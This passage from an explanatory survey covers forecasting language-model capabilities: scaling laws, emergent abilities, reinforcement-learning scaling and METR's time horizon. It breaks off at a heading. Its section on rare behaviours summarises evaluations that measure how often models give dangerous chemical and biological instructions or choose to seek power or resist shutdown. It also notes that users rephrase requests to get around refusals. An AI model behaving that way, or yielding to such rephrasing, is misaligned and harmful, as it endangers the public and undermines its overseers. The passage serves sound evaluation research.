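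Bhagia and colleagues' predictions were within 2 points on four tasks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, and missed by about 4 points on average over all eight. When they used the same small runs to predict accuracy directly from model size and data, without first predicting loss, the average error was over 30 points, so the method made a large difference. For some of the worst-predicted tasks, general loss worked better than task loss, but a forecaster would need to know this before seeing the large model's results.

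When a small model's loss on a task fluctuated a lot near the end of training, the prediction for the large model also tended to be poor, with a correlation of 0.82 across tasks. A forecaster could use the size of these fluctuations to decide which predictions to trust.

### Choosing between sets of training data

Whether an error of 4 points matters depends on the decision. Developers often use small runs to choose training data, and for that they need only the right ranking. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured how often small runs rank training sets correctly. They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 sets of training text, 14 sizes from 4 million to a billion parameters, and three random seeds, which vary the starting parameters and data order. For each pair of training sets, they checked whether the set that looked better at a small size also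 produced the better billion-parameter model, judged by its average score on ten tasks.

Comparing models with 150 million parameters identified the better data set in a pair about 80% of the time, versus 50% for a coin toss. That means about 60 wrong choices among the 300 possible pairs. Many of these may have made little difference, since the measure counts a wrong choice between two nearly equal sets as heavily as a serious mistake. Chance also played a part, as even at a billion parameters, scores on most tasks could vary between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 points.

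Magnusson and colleagues then tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws across several model sizes, and none led to better choices of training set for the same compute than ranking models at one size. This is surprising, because scaling laws can in principle predict that one training set will overtake another as models grow, which a ranking at one size cannot do. Noise in the extrapolations may have cancelled that advantage.

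A better measure of small models' performance helped more. Accuracy counts only whether the correct answer is the model's top choice, so it may not change when the model's probability for that answer rises from 1% to 10%. Switching from accuracy to the probability of the correct answer raised the share of correct decisions on two coding benchmarks from near chance to about 80%, but it did not help on two mathematics benchmarks. The compute needed for useful rankings also differed greatly between tasks. ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, needed 100,000 times less than some other tasks, while BoolQ, a reading task, became predictable only from partly trained versions of the target models.

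These results come from target models with only a billion parameters. They support using small runs to choose data at that scale, but the ranking of datasets might change in models hundreds of times larger.

### How many tasks follow a smooth law?

Predictions can be accurate for an average of tasks but fail for many of the individual ones. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined all 46 tasks from Gadre and colleagues and found that scores followed a straight line, after a standard transformation of the loss, on only 18 of them (39%).

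The other 28 tasks deviated in several ways. Some showed inverse scaling, where performance fell as the loss improved. Others showed nonmonotonic scaling, where performance changed direction, for example by falling and then rising. Some improved noisily, and others showed no trend. In what the paper calls breakthrough scaling, performance stayed flat and then rose sharply, as it does with emergent abilities.

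The 39% figure applies to these tasks and these fairly small models. On some of the 46 tasks, such as MMLU, the models scored close to chance, so there was little trend to fit. Whether performance on a task scales smoothly can also depend on the details of the experiment. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, scaled irregularly in Gadre and colleagues' models but smoothly in Magnusson and colleagues', which had different designs and were tested with a different number of answer choices.

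Even the choice of validation text, which researchers keep out of training and use to measure loss, can change which training data looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader mixture that includes code. They used CoQA, a task that asks questions about a passage in the form of a conversation. At the same loss, the RedPajama models scored higher on CoQA when loss was measured on C4 text, but the C4 models scored higher when it was measured on computer code.

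Both comparisons used the same models and CoQA scores, and only the loss differed. The likely explanation is that training on code lowers a model's loss on code more than it improves its answers about a passage. A RedPajama model with the same loss on code as a C4 model may therefore be worse at reading comprehension.

This is why *Small-Scale Experiments* requires the pretraining data to stay fixed. It relies on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data and with the same loss have about the same capabilities, even if their sizes, designs or hyperparameters differ. The researchers checked this on a few simple tasks for the two transformer designs, and all the models followed the same trend.

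Under this condition, a developer can choose the design that reaches a given loss with the least compute, without predicting any task score. But the developer still can't predict what a model will be able to do at a new, lower loss. The condition also rules out choosing training data by loss alone, so DataDecide had to measure task performance directly.

### After reinforcement learning

In 2023, forecasters could reasonably treat the pretrained model as a guide to the finished one, because OpenAI found that GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice exams before and after its later training. Since then, developers have put much more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and receives a reward for good answers, making it more likely to produce similar ones. Pretraining loss doesn't measure the resulting gains, so researchers have looked for separate scaling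 laws for reinforcement learning.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after compute C, R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the highest share the training can reach. C_mid is the compute that gives half of the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Khatri and colleagues fitted this curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor) of a training run for an 8-billion-parameter model. The fitted curve closely predicted the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

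This extrapolation is much shorter than those for pretraining loss. It used the first half of a run to predict the second half, with the same model and training problems, and the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. It can still save money, because training methods that lead at small budgets sometimes fall behind at larger ones, and researchers can use the fitted curves to spot this early. The ceiling A depends on the method as well as the model. One change to the precision of the calculations raised it from 0.52 to 0.61.

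The choice of formula can matter even when extrapolating to only twice the compute. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, 2026) trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics and another on mathematics and some coding. They fitted the S-shaped curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, by which point each run had used nearly twice as much compute.

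A straight line and an S-shaped curve both fitted the early data almost perfectly. Later, the copy trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the other copy levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. The early fit gave no sign of which would happen. Predictions were reliable for mathematics, but less so for coding and planning. Effects outside the training subject also depended on the starting model. The same mathematics training moved scores on many other tasks in opposite directions for Qwen and Gemma, two families of openly available models.

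The best simple indicator of how much a model will gain from reinforcement learning may be its pass@k before that training starts. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to models taken from early stages of pretraining, and found that those with higher pass@k beforehand generally had higher pass@k afterwards. This helps rank models, though part of the relationship may reflect that some had been pretrained for longer.

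After a model has been trained to imitate worked solutions, its score can be a misleading guide to how well it will perform after reinforcement learning. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports that training on more worked solutions raised Mistral models' scores both before and after reinforcement learning. For Qwen3 models, it substantially raised scores beforehand but made no difference to the final result. Training on the same solutions more times could even raise the early score and lower the final one, so choosing the model with the higher early score could mean choosing the worse model.

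*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) examines which individual problems a model will learn to solve in post-training. Across eighteen training runs on two starting models, independent runs on the same starting model tended to fix the same problems, but those problems differed between the two models. The gains are therefore at least partly predictable, since separate runs would not agree if chance decided which problems they fixed. The best predictors were models that had already been through post-training, and signals available before any training run did worse.

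### More computation when answering

A model's performance also depends on how much computation it uses to answer. It can use more by trying a problem many times and keeping an answer that passes a check. If the model solves problem i with probability pᵢ on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k. The metric pass@k is the average of this chance over all problems.

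Two models with the same average success on one attempt can perform very differently when given many attempts. Suppose one has a 10% chance of solving each problem, and the other always solves the same tenth of the problems and never solves the rest. Both score 10% with one attempt. With 20 attempts per problem, where one success is enough, the first scores about 88% and the second still scores 10%. To predict the result of many attempts, a forecaster needs to know how success varies across problems, especially the hard ones, and an average loss doesn't show this.

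*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) combines the pretraining formula with pass@k to choose model size, amount of training data and number of attempts together. As the title indicates, this favours training a smaller model on more data than would minimise loss for the same training compute. A smaller model costs less to run, so the same budget allows more attempts. The model with the lowest pretraining loss may therefore not perform best for the total money spent.

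Reinforcement learning further complicates the forecast because it can raise success on one attempt while lowering success within many attempts. After Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model on mathematics, it solved more problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, on a single attempt, but fewer within 1,024 attempts. On a planning task called BoxNet, which the model had rarely solved before, both measures improved. Single-attempt success rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and success within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning consistently improved single-attempt success in chess models with 20 to 680 million parameters. It helped less with success within 16 attempts, for which more pretraining was often a better use of the compute.

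## Why do some abilities appear without warning?

Forecasters can extend a trend only if smaller models show one. On some tasks, models across a wide range of sizes score no better than guessing, and then a larger model does well. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have.

One example from Wei and colleagues is a test of adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Google's LaMDA models improved sharply only at 68 billion parameters and 10²³ FLOP. The size at which an ability appears therefore isn't fixed, and Wei and colleagues note that better training data may lower it.

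When scores stay flat as models grow, researchers can also misdiagnose the cause. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a different kind of model. PaLM, which had the same basic design, later beat guessing when Google scaled it from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters.

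Researchers disagree about what causes such jumps, and the cause affects how well forecasters can predict them. If the scoring rule hides steady progress, a better rule will reveal it. But no score from smaller models will show whether a larger model will gain an ability if identical training runs turn out differently by chance.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model must get all of them right, and its errors on different steps are independent. If its accuracy on each step rises from 80% to 95%, its success rate on the whole task rises from about 11% to about 60%.

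| Accuracy on each step | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |

If a problem has ten steps and a model must get all of them right, raising its accuracy on each step from 50% to 80% adds 11 points to its score, and going from 80% to 95% adds another 49. At 50%, a model given 100 such problems will most likely solve none, so its score will look the same as that of a model that can't do any of the steps. Quanta Magazine reports that when three researchers scored addition by how many digits were right, the improvement became gradual.

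Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six emergent tasks, they found that small models assigned more probability to the correct answers as they grew, while their accuracy stayed close to chance. But they thought the scoring rule was at best a partial explanation, because it does not explain why accuracy on the steps rises, and because jumps also occur on tasks with only one step. They also could not use the smoother measure to predict the model size at which accuracy would rise sharply.

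In the ten-step example, a formula converts step accuracy into task success. Real tasks have steps of unequal difficulty and errors that tend to occur together, so forecasters have to estimate the conversion from models that already succeed sometimes. Changing the scoring method doesn't avoid the problem if people need the whole answer, since a program with one wrong step in ten may not run at all.

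### Wrong answers in multiple-choice tests

A multiple-choice question usually requires only one answer, so compounding steps can't explain a jump in the same way. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2025) looked for another cause, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. They measured how closely the score on each question tracked training compute at each stage of converting a model's output into accuracy.

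The calculation starts with the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer out of everything it could write next. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-likelihood had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. Converting it to an ordinary probability leaves the rank correlation unchanged, because the models stay in the same order. That probability is then divided by the total for all the listed options to give the correct option's share, which had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for only about 40% of the questions. Marking each question right or wrong, based on whether the correct option has the largest share, weakened the correlation with compute further.

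The link weakens because the later scores depend on the wrong options too. Here is a made-up question with four options:

| Model | Probability of correct option | Probabilities of wrong options | Correct option's share | Brier score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 2% | 1%, 1%, 1% | 40% | 0.48 | Right |
| Larger | 10% | 12%, 2%, 1% | 40% | 0.60 | Wrong |

The larger model gives the correct option five times as much probability, but it gives one wrong option even more, so the answer goes from right to wrong. The correct option's share of the probability on the four options stays the same, and the Brier score, summed here over those options, gets worse. Replacing accuracy with a continuous score therefore doesn't necessarily help, and Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that the Brier score did not restore the link with compute.

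One proposal is to predict the probability a model assigns to each wrong option on every question. These probabilities tend to rise with the probability of the correct option, but for any given value of that probability, they vary by many orders of magnitude. Nobody yet knows whether such forecasts would work.

The correlations for accuracy somewhat overstate the problem. An answer to a single question is either right or wrong, so its rank correlation with model size can't exceed about 0.87, even if every model above some size answers correctly and every smaller one doesn't. If only the largest tenth of the models answer correctly, the limit is about 0.52. Forecasters also usually want the average over many questions. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues argue that shifts among wrong options don't simply cancel out in an average, but Bhagia and colleagues still predicted average accuracy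 on MMLU to within 2 points.

### Thresholds that survive a change of score

Some abilities still appear suddenly when measured with continuous scores. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same pretraining loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of the twelve test sets, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, all exam questions or mathematics word problems in English and Chinese, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2.

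Du and colleagues still found the threshold on the two exam benchmarks when they measured the probability of the correct answer. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but it was still no better than the score from giving each of four options 25%, which is 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. The models were probably just becoming less confident in wrong answers.

This is evidence against the view that jumps come only from discontinuous scoring, but the model may still be making progress that the measure doesn't detect. Du and colleagues compare the probability of the correct answer with guessing, so they appear to be using its share of the total probability given to the options. As the made-up question shows, that share can stay flat while the model gives the correct answer increasing probability.

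If we know that an ability appears at a loss of 2.2, we can use a scaling law to work out how large a model must be to reach that loss. But Du and colleagues found the threshold by training models that had crossed it. The figure also can't be applied to another developer's models, because loss depends on the training text and how the developer splits it into tokens.

Model design can impose a threshold too. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers. This example shows that some jumps are real, but not how many useful or dangerous abilities have such a threshold. Large models may already have enough layers for most of them.

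### Luck in training

Most scaling curves use a single training run at each model size, so some jumps may be partly luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small models that were identical except for their random seeds. In one experiment, models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the 200 runs split into a group that did well and a group that did badly.

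The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, but the most common result jumped once successful runs outnumbered failed ones. Training only one model at each size can also make this gradual change look sudden. Suppose the chance of success is 20%, 50% and 80% at three sizes, and a researcher trains one model at each. The results have a 64% chance of showing a clean jump from failure to success, equally likely at the second size or the third. They also have a 20% chance of showing a larger model failing where a smaller one succeeded.

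The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer, so the scoring rule did not create them. Success also required a minimum model size. Models with one layer never learned to add longer numbers, however wide they were, and highly successful runs first appeared at three layers. That is well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so a curve drawn from single runs would put the minimum too high.

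Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much. Zhao and colleagues instead took a Qwen model with 500 million parameters, reset its final attention layer and output layer to random values, and trained it further with 80 different seeds. One-tenth of the training data came from MMLU. Some runs scored near 0% on MMLU, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because they hadn't learned to answer in the required format. Others reached 25% or more. When the researchers repeated this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, every run scored around 25% or above.

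So in this experiment luck mainly determined whether the model learned the format, which is less worrying than if it had determined what the model knew. But the ordinary training loss did not split into groups, so a forecaster could have predicted it very well without knowing whether a particular run would succeed on MMLU.

For a forecast of a single run, the irreducible error is 0.25 when half the runs at that size succeed and 0.09 when nine in ten do. Chance therefore matters most near the transition and hardly at all far from it. In principle, a forecast could also use the random seed, since repeating a run exactly would give the same result, but nobody knows how to predict the result from a seed without doing the training.

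It's unclear how much of this luck remains in the largest models. The variation between seeds in DataDecide was usually far smaller than the gap between Zhao and colleagues' groups. But DataDecide used only three seeds per setting, and a failure that affects one run in ten has a 73% chance of not appearing in three runs.

Luck also matters less for predicting when an ability will first appear in any model. If each training run has a 30% chance of producing the ability, five independent runs have an 83% chance of producing it at least once.

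### Fine-tuning small models

Fine-tuning small models, which means training them further on examples of the task, can give an earlier warning. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuned models began to improve at a higher pretraining loss than models that saw only a few examples in the prompt. More fine-tuning data moved this point further towards weaker models.

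Snell and colleagues describe the jump with a line that is flat and then bends upwards:

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the pretraining loss, B is the score of a model that hasn't yet improved, E is the loss at the bend, and A is the slope after it. They fine-tuned saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on different amounts of data, D, and fitted E = k(log D)^α + C. They then reduced D to the few examples in an ordinary prompt to predict the loss at which models would acquire the ability without fine-tuning. They checked the predictions against 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models.

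On all four tasks, the prediction was within 0.1 nats of the true point (a nat is the unit of loss when loss is calculated with natural logarithms). Snell and colleagues then left out the strongest of the small models to test how early the method would work. The table shows how much more compute went into the first model with the ability than into the strongest model used in a successful forecast.

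| Task | Reach in compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (mathematics word problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

Forecasts from earlier models failed, and on GSM8K one forecast failed even though an earlier one had succeeded. If training compute for the largest models grows fivefold a year, as it has recently, this reach equals 5 to 11 months. That could help a company plan its next model, but it's much less than the thousandfold reach of OpenAI's forecast for programming problems that small models could sometimes solve.

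Snell and colleagues also tried a harder programming benchmark, APPS, on which the LLaMA 2 models almost always failed. They predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They couldn't test this because they didn't have a larger model trained on the same data. The forecast shows that 0.1 nats can cover a large increase in model size, since the predicted point was only about 0.15 nats beyond the largest LLaMA 2 model, which had 70 billion parameters.

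The method also needs training examples, which could be a problem for work that combines many skills, where Snell and colleagues expect fine-tuning on one task to help less. It also depends on a link between abilities and pretraining loss, which may not hold for future models that acquire abilities through reinforcement learning.

### Finer scores and signs inside the network

Finer scores can detect progress without extra training. In the ten-step example, a model with 50% step accuracy solves about one problem in a thousand, so 100 attempts would probably produce no successes, but 10,000 would produce roughly ten. Like OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's pass rates, this method fails on problems the model never solves. Finer scores can also mislead on multiple-choice tests, where a rise in the probability of the correct answer may be offset by a rise in the probability of a wrong one.

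Training many small models with different seeds could provide another warning. If 5% of runs can do a task, a single run will probably fail, but 50 runs have a 92% chance of including at least one success. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that these rare successes appear before the typical run improves, though the evidence so far comes only from small experiments.

Researchers also look for changes inside the network that might precede a jump in scores. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes several internal structures that models form during training, including representations of intermediate results in arithmetic. To use such a structure as an early indicator, a forecaster would need to know that it reliably appears before the ability, and how long before. Finding the structure in a model that can already do arithmetic doesn't establish either. For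 now, forecasting from internal structures is much less developed than forecasting from fine-tuning.

### Rare behaviour in a finished model

A model can also surprise its developers without getting any larger, because a test with a thousand queries may miss behaviour that appears once the model is answering billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such behaviour from small tests. They estimated each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to that query with the behaviour. This probability is more informative than a single response, because a model that refuses a query once may still show the behaviour on one attempt in a thousand.

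Jones and colleagues then looked at the riskiest queries. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. They assume that, for large n, it follows

−log Q(n) = g · n^(−h)

where g and h are constants fitted to the ten riskiest queries in the test. For example, suppose that Q is 0.01% for one query in 100 and 0.1% for one in 1,000. The formula then gives 0.6% for one in 10,000 and 2% for one in 100,000. A developer can use this to estimate how risky the worst query will be, or the chance that the behaviour appears at all. Low risks add up, so 100,000 queries with an elicitation probability of 0.001% each have a 63% chance of producing the behaviour at least once.

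Their main test used requests for instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances, put to several of Anthropic's Claude models. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average miss was a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, some misses must have been much larger than that. Most of the probabilities were tiny, however, because the researchers measured the chance of one exact piece of text. Fitting a standard bell-shaped distribution to all the queries did worse. Its average miss was a factor of about 250, and it underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for their method.

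In a smaller test that was closer to real use, the researchers sampled whole responses and checked for a keyword that would make the instructions useful. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. In another test, with multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down, the average error was 0.05. It rose to 0.14 when no query in the small sample had pushed the model above 50%, which is when a developer most needs the forecast. Forecasts based on the bell-shaped distribution had an error of 0.18 in those cases, so the method was only modestly better.

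*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also uses risks measured on a sample of queries to predict the highest risk among new ones. If F is the share of queries whose risk is no higher than some limit, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds the limit is 1 − Fⁿ. When one query in a thousand exceeds it, the chance that at least one of a thousand new queries will is 63%. The researchers tested this on 7,725 queries (25 paraphrases of each of 309 originals), using 30% of them to predict the other 70%. They were therefore forecasting for little more than twice as many queries as they sampled, whereas Jones and colleagues forecast for up to a thousand times as many. If no query in the sample exceeds the limit, counting gives an estimated chance of zero, so longer forecasts need an assumption about the unseen extremes, such as Jones and colleagues' formula.

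Jones and colleagues assume in their tests that new queries come from the same source as the old ones. But people who want dangerous information change their requests when a model refuses, and ordinary users find new uses for the model. A larger sample of old queries would not fix this, because it may not include a new way around the model's refusals.

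## How far can trends across released models be extended?

Most forecasters can't train a series of small models, so they rely on release dates, benchmark scores and sometimes estimates of training compute for models that many companies built in different ways. These public data have supported useful forecasts about a year ahead. Longer forecasts depend heavily on the assumed rate of progress, and progress appears to have sped up around 2024. They also depend heavily on whether anyone can still build tests hard enough to measure further progress.

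### One ability behind many benchmarks

A scaling law for one developer's models does not carry over directly to another's, because developers differ in how much performance they get from the same compute. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) deals with this by relating compute to a measure of general ability, and that measure to benchmark scores. The paper uses about 100 public models, without needing to train any.

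The method starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so one weighted sum of the scores, called the first principal component (PC-1), captures most of the differences between models. It accounts for about 80% of the variance in benchmark scores, according to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025). Ruan and colleagues used the top three components and assumed that families of models differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into ability.

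An S-shaped curve then converts ability into a score on a particular benchmark:

score = σ(βS + α), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

S is ability, β sets how steep the curve is, and α sets where it rises. If β is 1 and α is 0, raising S from −4 to −3 lifts the score from 2% to 5%, but raising it from 0 to 1 lifts the score from 50% to 73%. Steady growth in ability can therefore look like a sudden jump on a hard benchmark.

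Ruan and colleagues found that several supposedly emergent abilities followed smooth curves of this kind and could be predicted from weaker models. They also used simpler, non-agentic benchmarks to accurately predict how well models such as GPT-4 would perform as agents, which use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. As with OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's pass rates, however, the forecaster still needs some models whose scores have begun to rise.

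### From release dates to scores

To forecast how a model that nobody has built yet will perform, one also has to predict its ability. Pimpale and colleagues compared six forecasting methods. Two predicted benchmark scores directly from training compute or release date. The other four first predicted an intermediate measure of ability with a straight line, then converted it to a score with an S-shaped curve. The intermediate measure was either PC-1 or the model's Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. A model's Elo rating rises when its answer is chosen.

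They backtested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups and tested each method on the second, third and fourth groups, each time fitting it to all the earlier groups. They scored the methods only on frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten (or, for methods based on compute, no model with less compute). The table gives the root-mean-square error, where 0.10 is a typical miss of about 10 percentage points.

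| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The best method predicted PC-1 from release date, and then benchmark score from PC-1. Release date reflects better training methods as well as more compute, which would explain why it predicted better than compute did. However, the differences between the leading methods are small and rest on few frontier models. Some of the test periods were only two months long, so the backtest is weak evidence of how well the methods forecast a year or more ahead. Pimpale and colleagues compared the methods only with each other, not with a baseline such as a forecast of no change.

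### The forecast for SWE-bench Verified

For their actual forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used Elo instead of PC-1, because almost every leading model had an Elo rating but many lacked the benchmark scores needed for PC-1. One benchmark they forecast was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects. To solve each problem, a model has to change the project's code so that it passes tests the model can't see.

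Scores on this benchmark depend a lot on the scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and manages its attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with a simple scaffold and 62% with the best public one. Pimpale and colleagues therefore made separate forecasts for January 2026, predicting 54% for models with a simple scaffold and 87% for the best systems (their introduction gives 55% and 85%). They warned that both might be too low because they had not allowed for models that use more computation on each answer.

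The forecast for the best systems was about 6 points higher than the 80.9% Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. That miss is within the typical error in the backtest, and a forecast of no change from 62% would have missed by 19 points. The 54% forecast is harder to score because a fair test would need the same simple scaffold and the same limits on each attempt.

The benchmark later turned out to be faulty. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed, and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A programmer who solved every problem correctly but failed all of those faulty tests would score 84%, below the forecast of 87%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would push scores up. The forecast predicted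 the published score fairly well, but it's unclear how much of that score reflects programming ability.

Pimpale and colleagues also assumed, in fitting an S-shaped curve, that scores on SWE-bench Verified could reach 100%. If bad tests made scores level off below that, the result would look like a slowdown in ability. A forecaster would have had to audit the problems in advance to avoid this, and a better curve-fitting method would not have helped.

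### METR's time horizon

Even a sound benchmark soon becomes too easy. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, from the newsletter Second Thoughts, points out that researchers then replace it with a harder one whose scores aren't comparable, so there is no long trend to extend. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, tried to solve this by measuring every task by how long it takes a person.

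Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced METR's measure, the time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve:

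P(success) = σ(a(log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for a task, and a sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. Suppose the logarithm is to base 2 and a is 0.6. A model with a 12-hour horizon would then succeed on 35% of 24-hour tasks, 65% of six-hour tasks and 80% of tasks that take about 2.4 hours.

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take people 12 hours, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and the chance of success on each task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a range that includes GPT-5's estimated horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had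 mixed results on the rest. METR's tasks are also tidier than most paid work, so the horizon is not a forecast of what agents will do in practice.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that the trend might have sped up since 2024. METR (2026) published new estimates in January, using 228 tasks instead of 170. Over the whole period the doubling time was still about 196 days, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

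### One forecast with four doubling times

The choice of doubling time makes a big difference to forecasts within a year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later, so if the doubling time is d days, its forecast horizon is 60 × 2^(346/d) minutes.

| Doubling time | Basis | Forecast for February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | Just under seven months, the long-run trend known in early 2025 | 3.2 hours |
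| 131 days | Models since 2023, new tasks | 6.2 hours |
| 109 days | Models since 2024, old tasks | 9.0 hours |
| 89 days | Models since 2024, new tasks | 14.8 hours |

METR measured a horizon of about 12 hours. The 89-day forecast came closest, but nobody could have made it in February 2025, because METR calculated that rate in January 2026 using models released during the year being forecast. The seven-month trend is the fairer test, and it gave about a quarter of the measured horizon. A forecaster in early 2025 could also have used the hint of faster growth since 2024, but that was based on only about six models.

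The measurement is also very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The 3.2-hour forecast falls below this range, so the long-run trend was probably too slow. But the other three forecasts fall within it, and one model isn't enough to determine which of those rates was right.

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, the part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme estimates. This lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. If the correction for Claude Opus 4.6 was near that maximum, its uncorrected horizon was about 15 hours, almost exactly the 89-day forecast. The 89-day rate also predates the correction, so it is probably a little too fast.

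### Too few long tasks

The confidence interval is so wide because METR has few tasks that the best models fail. Finding the task length at which success drops to 50% requires tasks on both sides of that length. In the January 2026 set, only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, so the other lengths were estimates.

In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. Extending the trend from Claude Opus 4.6 to late November 2026 gives a horizon of about 31 hours if it doubles every 207 days and about 113 hours if it doubles every 89 days. METR could not have distinguished between these two forecasts using those tasks, even though one is more than three times the other.

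Longer tasks are expensive to make. METR would have to pay for 3,200 hours of specialist work to time two people on each of 50 tasks that each take 32 hours, not counting failed attempts. Many tasks that remain hard for AI are also hard to score automatically.

METR released an updated set of tests on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities relevant to AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement. In one test, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of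 the designs useful.

### Bad tasks, cheating and human times

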